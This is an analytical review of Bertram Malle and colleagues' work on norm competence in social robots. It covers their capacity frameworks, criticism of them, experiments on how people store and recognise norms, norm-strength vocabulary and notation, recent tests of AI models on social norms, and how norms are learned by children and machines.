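| Norm capacity, 2015 | represent, activate | learn | – | apply | – | – |
| Handbook chapter, 2019 | moral norms | needed to acquire norms | – | moral action | moral communication | vocabulary, moral judgment |
| Norm competence paper, 2019 | represent, activate | learn, update | resolving norm conflicts | deploy | in passing | – |

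Apart from Scheutz's first statement, learning is a separate heading only in the lists about norms, and judging other people appears only in the lists about moral competence. Malle and his colleagues therefore dropped affect, vocabulary and blame mostly because they had turned to the narrower subject of norms. They did not conclude that a moral robot could do without these three, and the handbook chapter still includes two of them.

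The lists have continued to vary. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) refers to how humans "represent, activate, and learn" norms. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control architecture for robots that recognise social norms, act on them and learn them over time. Learning and action appear most consistently in the recent lists, and communication is most often missing.

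### Earlier lists for artificial agents

Computer scientists had been dividing norm handling into separate parts for more than a decade before the Navy's project. Their field, normative multi-agent systems, studies programs that interact under shared rules. Jan Broersen and colleagues introduced one influential design, BOID, in 2001. A BOID agent has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and its character depends on which component takes priority when they conflict. In the library, a "social" agent would put its obligation to be quiet before its desire to take the call, while a selfish one would do the reverse.

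BOID has a clear account of conflict, but its designer supplies the obligations. In Giulia Andrighetto, Daniel Villatoro and Rosaria Conte's 2010 work on norm internalisation in artificial societies, agents recognise norms from what other agents do and communicate, decide whether to adopt them, and plan accordingly. An agent has internalised a norm when it complies without weighing up possible punishments. In the researchers' simulations, internalisation helped sustain cooperation. Recognising, adopting, deciding and planning correspond fairly well to learning, representation, reasoning and action, so much of the later list already existed in this field.

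Malle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers on multi-agent systems had discussed some of the same requirements, but "typically from a more behavioral and collective perspective". They present their own work as focusing on the cognitive properties of norms in individual agents. The criticism is fair for simulations that model only how a convention spreads through a population. It is less fair for BOID and the work on internalisation, because both give each agent an inner structure and model how norms operate within it.

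The psychologists mainly added evidence from people. They asked participants which norms apply in a boardroom or on a jogging path, and used the answers to decide what a norm representation should contain. A designer of artificial societies can choose any structure that produces cooperation, but the structure matters more for a robot in a nursing home, because the robot has to share its norms with the residents and discuss them.

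### Schmiljun's objections

The most detailed criticism of the elements comes from André Schmiljun of Humboldt University in Berlin, who went through them one by one in 2017. He asked whose norms a robot should have, and whether designers would have to choose them country by country. He doubted that detecting violations is as simple as Malle implied, since a robot that sees a police officer kill a dangerous terrorist has to understand why the act may have been necessary. He also thought Malle underrated emotion, and cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how much of human judgment is intuitive.

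Schmiljun called one part of the framework "contradictory". He read Malle as believing that robots can act reasonably but fearing that they could not pursue their own goals while respecting the community's values. This seems to be a misreading. Malle used "self-regulation" to mean holding back selfish desires, and he said in 2016 that a robot without such desires would have much less to hold back, not that robots could not regulate themselves.

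Malle raised the possible objection that a robot designed to be unselfish has no real choice and so no moral competence. He replied that no designer could prepare it for every future situation, so it could still go wrong through ignorance and learn from the mistake. It would also have to choose when faced with dilemmas in which every option violates some norm.

Schmiljun's 2019 paper is more sympathetic. He agrees that robots need moral competence but objects to building it out of elements, as if they were "separable objects" that a designer could swap or leave out. The phrase comes from the psychologist Georg Lind, who had criticised similar theories of human morality. This objection is in some tension with Schmiljun's earlier paper, in which he took Malle to mean that a robot is morally competent only if it has all five elements. He had some reason to, because Malle's Aarhus paper says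 that a social robot should ideally have them all, but the 2015 and 2016 papers explicitly allow partial competence.

Analyzing the capacities separately does not imply that they work separately, and Malle had described them to Stacey as an integrated network. The upper elements in the stack depend on the norm system, so a designer could not leave it out and keep them. Malle and Scheutz point out that young children can detect many violations before they can reliably build norms into their own plans, which suggests that one capacity can develop before another. Still, the objection has some force, because a designer who wanted to build only some of the elements would need to know the "complex dependencies" among the underlying abilities, which Malle wrote in 2016 would have to remain unexamined.

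Schmiljun also argues that the framework leaves out moral orientation. In Lind's theory, moral competence is the cognitive side of moral behaviour, the ability to solve conflicts by thinking and discussion instead of violence and deceit. Moral orientation is the affective side, the kinds of moral principle a person prefers. Lind follows the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg in distinguishing six types of orientation in three groups. A person may act to avoid getting hurt (preconventional), to respect the laws and order of society (conventional), or to uphold universal principles of justice (postconventional). Two people could be equally good at moral reasoning and still reach different decisions because their orientations differ.

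The best argument against adding a sixth element is that the norm system can already provide much of what it would add. Malle and Scheutz describe this system as a flexible hierarchy, with concrete rules at the bottom (don't eat with your fingers), principles in the middle (be polite to the elderly) and abstract values such as fairness at the top. At each level some norms count for more than others, and the context can change the order. A robot that consistently ranked fairness above obedience would show a recognisable orientation without a sixth element.

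This reply explains which principles a robot favours, but not why it follows them. Under the 2019 definition, an agent complies with a norm because other people follow and demand it, which comes close to Kohlberg's conventional level. A person with a postconventional orientation can reject a norm that everyone around them follows and demands. The norm competence paper does not explain how a robot could do that, except when the bad norm conflicts with another of the community's norms.

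## How norms are represented in the mind

The other four capacities in norm competence depend on norm representations, since nobody can reason about or teach a norm without representing it in some form.

Because researchers cannot observe mental representations of norms directly, Malle's group infers them from what people write, and how quickly they press a key, after seeing a picture of a place. The group concludes that people store norms by context, so a library brings to mind library norms and not restaurant norms. It also concludes that people store prescriptions differently from prohibitions, and that norms come in degrees, so a person knows both that a community forbids something and how strongly.

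If all three claims are right, a robot could retrieve a short list of things to do whenever it enters a room, check its prohibitions only when it considers a doubtful action, and attach a number to every norm.

### Listing the norms of a scene

Malle and colleagues tested the first two conclusions in 2021 with what they call the norm generation task. They began with 40 familiar settings and kept only public ones, where people are most likely to share norms. The final eight were a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest.

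The 119 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each saw pictures of four of the scenes. They first read a sentence that gave them a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer have different norms in the same restaurant. They then had 60 seconds per picture to type as many answers as they could. Some people listed what they were supposed to do there, some what they were allowed to do, and others what they were not allowed to do. Two coders then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

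People listed an average of 6.37 prescriptions and 4.95 prohibitions per scene. They also agreed less about prohibitions. On average, 37% of participants named each of the ten most common prescriptions for a scene, compared with 27% for each of the ten most common prohibitions.

To measure how context-specific norms are, the researchers took the ten most common answers for each of the eight scenes, which gave 80 for each type of norm. They then counted how many appeared in only one scene's top ten. This was true of 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions, but only 48.8% of prohibitions.

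The finding that people link prescriptions more tightly than prohibitions to their contexts differs from the pattern in many areas of psychology, where bad things have a stronger effect than good ones. Malle and colleagues explain it by what each type of norm is for. People use prescriptions to decide what to do next, so it helps to have them in mind on arrival. A prohibition is useful only to someone who is considering the forbidden act, and there are endless acts to forbid. For example, a beach that bans nudity may need an explicit rule because some beaches allow it, but no beach allows murder, so visitors don't need to think of that rule when they arrive.

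### Recognising a norm

People might list fewer prohibitions simply because it is hard to think of things not to do. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, the norm recognition task, in which participants only had to answer yes or no. They recruited 360 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 322 after removing incomplete and unusable data.

Each participant saw four of the same pictures and, for each picture, 14 actions shown one at a time. Seven were "local", meaning people in the first experiment had often listed them for that scene. The other seven were common answers for other scenes. Sarathy and colleagues report that, for permissions in the library, the local actions included reading and studying, and the others included running (from the jogging path) and filling boxes (from the harvest). If the picture has already activated the library's norms, people should recognise those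 norms faster than norms they have to look up in memory.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Said yes to actions from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say yes, local actions | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say yes, actions from other scenes | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

People recognised local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than prescriptions from elsewhere, and they recognised local permissions faster by nearly the same margin. They were slow to recognise all prohibitions, and slowest with local ones. Malle and colleagues had no ready explanation for this reversal. They suspected a fluke, because an ongoing replication with new scenes was finding that people were equally slow to recognise local prohibitions and those from elsewhere.

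Some of the slowness may come from the wording, since "Are you not allowed to do this here?" is awkward to answer with yes. The researchers had anticipated this and asked half of the prohibition group whether they were "forbidden" to do it instead. Participants answered that version about 100 ms faster, but still much more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions. The wording therefore explains only part of the gap, which was more than 400 ms.

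A broader version of the same worry, that people are slow to reach any verdict against an action however they store the norm, is harder to dismiss. People took longer to decide that something was not permitted (1,715 ms) than that it was not prescribed (1,443 ms). Malle and colleagues reason that denying a permission amounts to judging the action prohibited, and that people process prohibitions slowly, but a general slowness to judge against actions would also produce this pattern.

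The yes rates also weaken the first experiment's evidence that norms are specific to contexts. Participants accepted half of the prescriptions and two thirds of the prohibitions that came from other scenes. The 87.5% of prescriptions that were "unique" to a scene were therefore only unique in that people did not list them for other scenes, where many of them still apply. The researchers acknowledge that true context specificity may be lower than the generation task suggested.

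Malle and colleagues conclude that people have real difficulty telling a scene's own prohibitions from those of other scenes. They base this on d′, a measure of how well people tell two sets of items apart regardless of how inclined they are to say yes. A d′ of zero means that they can't tell the sets apart, and the average was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. The researchers therefore reject the explanation that people accept prohibitions from other scenes because prohibitions apply more widely than prescriptions. A rule against running, for example, might hold in a library, a restaurant and a boardroom. If that explanation were right, people would be correct to accept such prohibitions, and the result would not be evidence of how people store them.

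That conclusion goes too far. The d′ calculation counts every yes to an action from another scene as an error, so if the rule against running also holds in the library, a correct answer lowers the score. The measure corrects for a general habit of saying yes, but it cannot separate poor discrimination from rules that apply in many places. The better evidence is that people missed 17% of the local prohibitions and were slow to recognise the rest, while they missed 5% of the local prescriptions.

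The experiments show a clear difference in how easily people retrieve norms when asked what to do and when asked what not to do. It is less certain that people store two kinds of norm in memory. The coders reasonably treated "be quiet" and "don't talk" as the same norm, although the first tells people what to do and the second what not to do. A person could store one norm about noise and retrieve it quickly when asked what to do in a library, but slowly when asked what the library forbids.

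### How many experiments there were

Several papers from Malle's group report results of this kind, and they look like repeated confirmation. Most of them probably describe the same data.

The 2021 paper almost certainly shares its recognition data with a 2017 paper by Sarathy and colleagues, which it does not cite. Both papers describe a recognition task with the same number of recruits, the same six questions and the same split of seven local and seven other actions. The figures for permissions nearly match (97.2% and 66.1% in 2017, 98% and 65% in 2021). Sarathy and colleagues also wrote in 2017 that a separate investigation would deal with prohibitions, and the 2021 paper fits that description well.

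The 2017 and 2021 papers report different numbers of participants (100 and 119) for what otherwise appears to be the same generation experiment. In 2020, Malle and colleagues described a version with 80 participants that covered only prescriptions and prohibitions. That is about two thirds of 119, which fits if they left out the people who answered about permissions. The prescription results are identical, with 70 of the 80 norms unique and five pairs shared between scenes. The share of unique prohibitions differs slightly (46% instead of 48.8%), perhaps because someone recoded a few answers.

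In the 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues give a higher figure, reporting from "initial research" that 95% of prescriptions applied to only one context. They do not explain how they counted, so the figure is hard to check. It may come from the same data counted differently. If each of the five shared norms counts once instead of twice, 70 of 75 are unique, or about 93%. Shorter lists would also give a higher figure because they leave less room for overlap. The better figure to use is 87.5%, because the 2021 paper explains where it comes from.

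The only clearly separate confirmation is a replication that the 2021 paper summarises in a paragraph. The researchers recruited 120 new people for each type of norm and gave them 30 seconds per scene. Prohibitions were again fewer, less agreed upon and less specific to context, even when the question used the word "forbidden".

### Norms or scripts

Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway had used a similar method in 1983, asking people to list activities appropriate to various scenes. They took the answers to show how people sort scenes into categories. Malle and colleagues think the answers reveal norms as well. But the answers might instead come from a script, which is a person's knowledge of what normally happens in a familiar setting. A restaurant script, for example, includes sitting down, ordering, eating and paying.

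"What are you supposed to do here?" can mean "What do others expect of you?" or "What is this place for?", so some answers may name actions that nobody demands. When Sarathy and colleagues asked what people are allowed to do in a library, 84% of participants mentioned reading, more than any other action, while 32% mentioned "being quiet", usually late in the list. Reading is permitted there, but nobody demands it, and a visitor who only wants to sit down for a while breaks no norm. Similarly, Malle and colleagues give "putting on sunscreen" in 2020 as an example of the norms that people listed. Sunscreen is sensible on a beach, but other bathers are unlikely to object if someone doesn't use it.

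The researchers included two controls in their replication. In one, they asked people what they would *want* to do, and the answers only partly overlapped with the prescriptions. In the other, they asked people what came to mind when they saw the picture, and the overlap was smaller. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. When giving prescriptions, people were therefore not just listing what they would enjoy or whatever the picture reminded them of.

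Neither control rules out a script. To rule one out, the researchers would have needed to ask what people *usually* do there, or whether anyone would mind if they didn't do it. The best evidence against the script explanation is that the general pattern for prescriptions stayed the same when the question used "obligated" or "required", words that few people would apply to using sunscreen. However, the paper does not report whether people listed the same actions in response to these stronger words.

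The generation task had controls, but the speed results had no equivalent ones. People may recognise "reading" quickly after seeing a library because the two ideas are closely associated, not because of a norm. They would also recognise an action from the script more quickly.

Scripts and norms can overlap. Bicchieri holds that people's scripts for social situations contain norms, so paying the bill is both the usual last step of a restaurant meal and something the waiter will insist on. The experiments support the claim that people have fast, shared, context-specific knowledge of what to do in a place, but no one has yet measured how much of that knowledge is normative, meaning that it concerns behavior other people demand.

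The choice of scenes probably made norms look more context-specific than they are. Malle and colleagues picked scenes that were distinct from each other, so an action that suits one, such as harvesting vegetables, may not suit another, such as a boardroom. They accept that eight kinds of restaurant would have shared more norms, although they note that formal and informal restaurants do differ. The lack of dangerous places, however, may have made prohibitions look less context-specific than they are. The researchers note that such places might bring more prohibitions to mind, and perhaps more specific ones. A building site or a chemistry laboratory would be a good test of their explanation, because people there need to know what not to touch before they are tempted to touch it.

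The other limitation is that the participants were American online workers, and in the generation study 82% were white. The experiments show that norms vary by place within a single country, but none of them compares communities, even though the group defines a norm as always belonging to a community.

### Degrees of strength

Talking on the phone in a train is wrong, but much less so than pushing another passenger to the ground. Most formal work on norms ignores this difference and uses a single operator for everything forbidden. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle set out to show that people mentally represent how strong a norm is. He looked for evidence in language, because someone who teaches a norm usually indicates its strength. A parent can say that taking one's shoes off is "expected" or that it is "required".

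The first of Malle's four studies had 120 participants, of whom 94 gave usable answers. Each ranked 23 words from weakest to strongest, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions. Malle measured agreement by correlating each person's ranking with the group's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. People agreed roughly as well in recent studies that asked them to judge how good or bad various acts were, for which Malle calculated 0.68 for good acts and 0.72 for bad ones.

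In the second study, people rated about half as many words on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated with the earlier rankings at 0.98, so the order did not depend on the method. Malle also placed some words in two different lists, and they received almost the same ratings in both. For the third study, he asked people to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms. Agreement dropped to 0.57 for prescriptions and 0.68 for prohibitions. In the fourth study, 190 people both ranked and rated a final set of eight words per type, and agreement was between 0.74 and 0.83.

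These figures include everyone in the analysed samples. Malle also reports higher figures that exclude people whose answers ran opposite to the group's. Some of these people had probably read the scale in reverse. But excluding people who disagree is bound to raise agreement, and in the third study it removed 15 of the 101 people who had rated prescriptions, so the unadjusted figures are safer.

Malle selected five words on each side from the fourth study, choosing ones whose averages were clearly separate. The numbers are mean ratings on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely").

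| Step | Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | suggested | 5.4 | frowned upon | 4.3 |
| | encouraged | 6.3 | objectionable | 5.9 |
| | called for | 7.3 | unacceptable | 7.3 |
| | expected | 8.9 | barred | 9.5 |
| Strongest | required | 10.3 | forbidden | 10.6 |

Three words for permission fit in between. "Tolerated" leans slightly towards prohibition, "permitted" slightly towards prescription, and "discretionary" is neutral.

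The ordering looks solid, but the number of steps does not. Malle counted two words as separate when the 95% confidence intervals around their averages did not overlap. Those intervals shrink with more participants, so a larger study could probably have separated more words. The fifth step for prescriptions appeared only after he added "suggested" to fill a gap at the lower end. Five levels are convenient for a questionnaire, but there is no strong reason to think the mind uses exactly five.

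The more basic objection is that ranking words is not the same as ranking norms. The studies establish that English speakers share a vocabulary for the strength of norms, but not that a person's memory of the library's phone rule includes how strong the rule is. The person might work that out when asked, for instance by imagining how annoyed the other readers would be.

Malle replies that several different sets of words could fill the four or five levels, so the results reflect more than the meanings of particular words. That weakens the objection that he measured quirks of individual words, but every set still consists of words. He also names some of the research that would settle whether people store strength with the norm. If they do, the strength they assign to a norm should predict how harshly they judge someone who breaks it, and two people who disagree about an act should often assign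 it different strengths. He did not test either prediction in these studies. He also leaves open whether the words keep their strength when applied to different acts, so that an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one.

Norms almost certainly differ in strength, since people treat some violations as worse than others. Malle has given researchers a usable way to ask about these differences, but how the mind keeps track of them is still unknown.

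### Writing a norm down

Malle and his colleagues have tried to fit these findings into a notation that a computer could use. They started from the form that Sarathy and colleagues used for the library:

C → D(A)

D stands for any of the three types of norm, so the formula means "if the context is C, then action A is prescribed" (or prohibited, or permitted).

The arrow has trouble with people outside the library and people who have already broken a rule, and it also doesn't allow exceptions. In classical logic, if C leads to a conclusion, then C together with any further fact leads to the same conclusion. So "if you are in a library, talking is forbidden" implies that talking is forbidden even if the library is on fire. In the 2020 paper's more ordinary example, a nurse's assistant robot should be quiet in a patient's room but should answer if the patient asks it something. With a strict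 arrow, the robot would have to be quiet and answer at the same time.

Malle and colleagues suggested the relation D(A, C) instead in 2019. It removes the unwanted inferences because nothing follows automatically about a context that differs from C, but it doesn't settle what to do in the new context. Their solution in 2020 was to treat "patient's room" and "patient's room when the patient asks a question" as two variants of a context, each with its own norms. A designer then has to decide how many of the very large number of possible variants to distinguish.

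Malle and colleagues also changed what C stands for. They think it more plausible that C becomes likely once enough of its usual features are present than that every condition on a long list must hold. For example, a library usually has shelves, desks and a librarian, but people still recognise one with no librarian in sight.

The next step was to let D vary in strength. In the 2019 version it takes a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. In the 2020 version it runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. The two scales are equivalent, since doubling a 2019 value and subtracting one gives the 2020 value.

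Neither paper explains the change, but some reasons seem fairly obvious. A scale from 0 to 1 suits people who are used to probabilities, and the team's earlier uncertainty intervals had the same limits. But strength is awkward to read on that scale, because a prohibition gets stronger as its number gets smaller. On the newer scale, a number's sign shows the type of norm and its size shows the strength. The newer scale also matches the word scale, with five steps on either side of permission.

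The full notation from 2020 has five parts:

N = (S, C, A, D<sub>f</sub>, P)

S is the community and P is prevalence, the share of the community that actually follows the norm. The small *f* stands for force, which is the strength of the norm. The library's rule about phone calls could look like this:

- S: visitors to an American public library
- C: being in the reading room
- A: talking on the phone
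- D<sub>f</sub>: −0.6
- P: 0.9

The numbers are only illustrative. The −0.6 assumes that readers would call a phone conversation there "unacceptable", a word that scored 7.3 out of 11, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This treats the ratings as real distances, which Malle says nobody has yet shown. It also oddly puts "suggested", the mildest prescription, above 0.4, giving it almost half the force of the strongest. The 0.9 is a guess that nine in ten visitors obey.

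The notation requires a designer to specify details that an ordinary rule leaves out, most importantly whose norm it is. It also separates the strength of a community's demand for a behavior from the behavior's prevalence, which is useful because the demand can persist after most members have stopped doing it. As a first approximation, the 2019 paper treated the strength of demand as depending on prevalence and on other factors, such as how serious the consequences are.

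Permissions still fit awkwardly because it isn't clear what P means for them. For example, someone who is permitted to whisper but stays silent has not failed to follow the permission.

The framework matches the human mind less well on prohibitions. It treats them as the mirror image of prescriptions on the scale from −1 to +1, and the 2020 paper stores both in one "norm cube", a table with contexts along one side, actions along another and deontic values along the third. To find the norms for a library, the robot takes the slice of the cube for that context, where actions with no entry count as irrelevant. Yet the same group's experiments suggest that contexts bring prescriptions to mind much more readily than prohibitions. If so, a model of the human mind should include this difference, which the cube leaves out. A robot may be better off without it, since it can look up both equally fast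 and has no obvious reason to copy the human delay. Malle and colleagues did suggest in 2019 that a robot should plan mainly from its prescriptions, but their reason was that checking every possible action against every prohibition could take too much computing.

### Networks of norms

The notation describes one norm at a time, but people must organise many. In 2019 Malle and colleagues proposed that the norms of a context form a network. Each node is an instruction, and the link between two nodes represents the probability that a context activates both. Strong or widely shared norms would be at the core of the network, with weaker or more disputed ones at the periphery.

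Malle and colleagues also expected norm networks to have "small-world" properties. In a small-world network, most nodes link to only a few neighbours, in tight clusters, but a short chain of links can connect any two nodes. A library's norms might form one cluster and a restaurant's another, connected by a general norm such as not shouting. Networks of word meanings have this structure, and Malle and colleagues predicted that norm networks would be even more tightly clustered because norms depend so much on context.

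There is little evidence that the mind represents norms as a network. The 2019 paper includes a network drawing of the prescriptions that people listed for a library, with larger circles for those that more people mentioned. But one can draw a network from almost any set of lists, such as shopping lists. The drawing would support the theory only if norms produced a different kind of network from other lists, and the paper does not compare them.

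The other evidence is that people tend to list widely shared norms first. In 2021 the correlation between a norm's place in the list and the share of people who mentioned it was −0.26, a weak relationship that accounts for about 7% of the variation. This pattern is also not specific evidence about norms, because people listing animals would probably start with common ones such as cats and dogs.

The core-and-periphery network is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, apart from that correlation, they had "no direct evidence yet" for how people organise norms. They don't know whether norms link directly to each other in memory or only seem to because the same places activate them. They also ask how a norm network could avoid the wrong associations. Tables and chairs are closely connected in memory, for example, but people are supposed to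 eat at tables and sit on chairs.

### How a context activates its norms

In their 2015 paper on norm networks, Malle and colleagues explored two models of how a situation brings its norms to mind, and the 2019 paper describes two such approaches in more detail. In one, which could be called the whole-context model, a person gathers features of the surroundings until they are confident of being in, say, a library, and this activates the entire set of library norms. In the feature model, each feature activates its own norms, so a chair activates a norm about sitting and someone giving a speech activates a norm about keeping quiet. The person doesn't need to decide what kind of place it is, and ends up with the right set of norms because the right features normally occur together.

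The models differ most in unusual settings. Suppose a library holds a party among its shelves. Under the whole-context model, a guest must classify the setting as "library" or "party" and gets one set of norms, unless they already know the category "party in a library". Under the feature model, the shelves activate one norm and the people with drinks activate others, and the guest has to deal with the conflict between them.

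The experiments cannot show which model is right, because each participant saw a complete scene and was given a role in it, so both the category and the features were available from the start. In 2021 the researchers leaned slightly towards the feature model when they suggested that people might perceive norms in parts of the physical environment, much as they see that a handle is for pulling. One could test this by showing people the same bookshelves in a library, a shop and a private home. If the shelves make people quicker to recognise "be quiet" in all three, that would support the feature model.

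The processes in the two models may also work together. In the 2019 account, a few salient objects could activate a few norms, which would help the person identify the place because norms are so specific to their contexts. The person could then look for further signs to confirm the guess. But if half of the prescriptions from other scenes also apply, as the recognition task suggests, norms are less specific and each one is a weaker clue to the place.

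### Whether machines can recognise a social context

Even a robot that knew the norms for every room perfectly would need to recognise which room it was in and what was happening there. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that machines had become good at classifying objects, but that recognising the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place, was "currently out of reach". They recommended putting robots in places with few contexts, such as a nursing home, and telling the robots which signs to look for.

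Vision-language models, AI systems that take in both images and text, have since made much of that judgment outdated. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from a person's own point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model must choose the best next action from five options and then the best justification. The top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. It scored only 22.1% without the video, so it was using the video to answer.

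Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote for 100 of the tasks. More than 70% of the errors came from poor judgment about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. This reverses the 2019 expectation that recognising the scene would be the main obstacle. However, the test does not measure context recognition alone, because its designers chose situations in which norms conflict. The models are also more than a year old.

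The same researchers found some support for storing norms by context, at least in machines. They had GPT-4o look up the five most similar situations in their collection, along with the right answers, before it answered a question. Its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while examples picked at random raised it only to 41.3%. The model apparently did better when it could find the norms for the kind of situation it faced.

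Later work gives perception a larger role. *NormViz* (2026) tests whether models can judge if the behaviour in a picture is acceptable in a named country. Every model had very low accuracy on its groups of images, and accuracy rose by 9 points in a test that isolated the models' trouble with interpreting the pictures. That rise is stronger evidence about the cause of errors than a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The two results are compatible if models interpret everyday American and European scenes well but have more trouble with culturally specific ones, such as an unfamiliar greeting or ceremony.

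Models also have trouble with roles. In a pilot study for *EgoGapBench* (2026), researchers added an option to each of 543 EGONORMIA questions, describing something visibly happening in the video. Models often picked it, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action did not have this effect. The models seem to confuse what someone in the scene is doing with what the person holding the camera ought to do. Malle's participants did not face this problem, because the experimenters told them their role.

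Machines already do very well when someone describes the context in words. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predicted norms with smaller errors than individual people made on the same scenarios. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares text with images, using five norms. GPT-4o scored 98.75% on text and 92.5% on images, but did less well with metanorms, norms about how to treat people who fail to enforce a norm.

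Language models can have difficulty with physical situations even when these are described in text. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether models can use a norm to work out which object a speaker means, and finds that they lack this kind of understanding in everyday physical settings. It suggests that one possible explanation is that people seldom write such norms down. This is plausible, since people rarely need to mention norms that everyone follows without thinking.

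Noticing a norm that nobody has pointed out is also harder than judging one in a question. *NormAct* (2026) trains a model to state the norm that applies, given a scene and an ordinary goal. The model named the right norm 67.3% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between types of task. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it identified the norm and included no advice that conflicted with it.

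*NormGym*, which places agents in communities with unfamiliar norms, gives the clearest measure of the remaining gap. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, but it completed them while respecting the local norms in only 55.3% of cases, compared with 88% for people. A language-model agent that already knew the norms did both in 90.7% of cases. Once it had the norms in a usable form, it could act on them about as well as a person, so most of the difficulty was in finding out what they were.

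## Learning norms

Malle and his colleagues considered learning the greatest challenge in building a norm-competent agent. In 2019, they wrote that a learner has to work out which actions each context prescribes, permits or prohibits, and then estimate how many people follow each norm and how strongly they demand it. They sorted the evidence into four kinds: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval.

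### Four kinds of evidence

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm, because a sign or a parent can state it outright. The wording can show how strong the norm is and also how common it is ("everyone here takes their shoes off"). But Malle and colleagues think people seldom give such instructions. Few laws are displayed publicly, and they suspect that spoken instructions are even rarer.

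Their evidence about speech comes from two case studies. In *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008) searched transcripts of two children talking with adults at home between the ages of two and a half and five. They looked for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", and found 1,333 conversations about moral issues. In these, the children mainly gave or asked for reasons, communicated feelings, and approved or disapproved. This suggests that moral talk at home has many purposes besides laying down rules, but it is weak evidence that adults rarely state rules, because the sample was very small and a search for moral words could easily miss a rule such as "take your shoes off".

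Instructions also leave a lot out. "Be quiet in here" doesn't settle whether whispering is allowed, or whether the rule still holds during a party. It also isn't always clear whose rule it is. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021) points out that a child whose mother wants a clean room may not know whether people in general expect this, which would make it a norm, or the mother just likes things clean.

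The second way to learn norms is to watch what people do. Someone new to a cafeteria can see whether other customers clear their own dishes. Behaviour is a good indication of how common a practice is, but not of why people do it. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, yet only standing in line is a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest uniformity as a clue, since people stand in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways. The clue is not very reliable, because people also walk upright in much the same way, though no norm requires it.

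Prohibitions are harder to learn by observation than prescriptions, because people usually obey a prohibition by not doing something, which gives an observer no visible action to learn from. A newcomer who spends an afternoon in a library will see nobody shouting, juggling or knitting. The library forbids shouting, but it probably has no rule about knitting, and perhaps nobody juggled or knitted only because nobody wanted to. The newcomer can't tell from these observations alone which of the three is forbidden.

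The consequences of behaviour can help separate norms from desires. If people give up something they would prefer, a norm may be the reason, as when everyone at the ice cream stand waits although they would rather be served at once. Another sign of a norm is that the behaviour benefits others, as tipping and holding a door open do. A rare action that visibly hurts someone, such as taking another person's ice cream, probably breaks a prohibition.

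Malle and colleagues treat costs mainly as evidence of prescriptions, but costs can also be evidence of some prohibitions. If every visitor to a park walks around a lawn when the shortest path leads across it, an observer can see the detour. But the observer has to know where the visitors were going and what they would have preferred, and even then the evidence is not conclusive, since the grass may be wet. Evidence of prescriptions can be inconclusive too. Helping a friend move house costs the helper something and benefits the friend, but people often do it out of affection rather than because a norm requires it.

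Approval and disapproval most directly show what people demand. When someone scolds a queue jumper, the queue jumper and everyone watching learn that the act was wrong, and the tone gives some idea of how wrong. Praise is much less informative because people rarely give it for simply following a norm, such as standing in line, and even more rarely for not doing something.

Disapproval also depends on somebody breaking the norm. If a community always obeys a prohibition, a newcomer never sees a violation being criticized, and would have to learn from instruction or from seeing people go out of their way to avoid the prohibited act. Malle and colleagues note that this is a problem for robots, because disapproval is least common in communities that follow their norms well, which is where one would most want a robot to learn.

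### Children and the rules of games

Malle and colleagues cite an experiment with a puppet to support the claim that children infer norms from behaviour as early as two or three. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An experimenter showed each child two ways to get a building block into a gutter at the end of a board, by pushing it with a bat or by tilting the board. In the experimental condition, the experimenter called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as an accidental mistake. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both as just things one could do. Each child took part in both conditions, with different games.

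A puppet called Max then arrived and tilted the board. In the experimental condition, he first said that he was going to dax. The researchers distinguished normative protests, such as "It does not go like this!", from commands such as "Take the stick!", which might express only a preference. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds showed the same tendency, but mostly through commands.

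In a second experiment, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then announced either that he would play the game or that he would build, and in both cases he built with the blocks in the ordinary way. The children protested far more when he had said he would play the game. In a simpler version, 24 two-year-olds showed a smaller difference and again made few normative protests. The three-year-olds apparently understood that the same act could be wrong inside the game and fine outside it.

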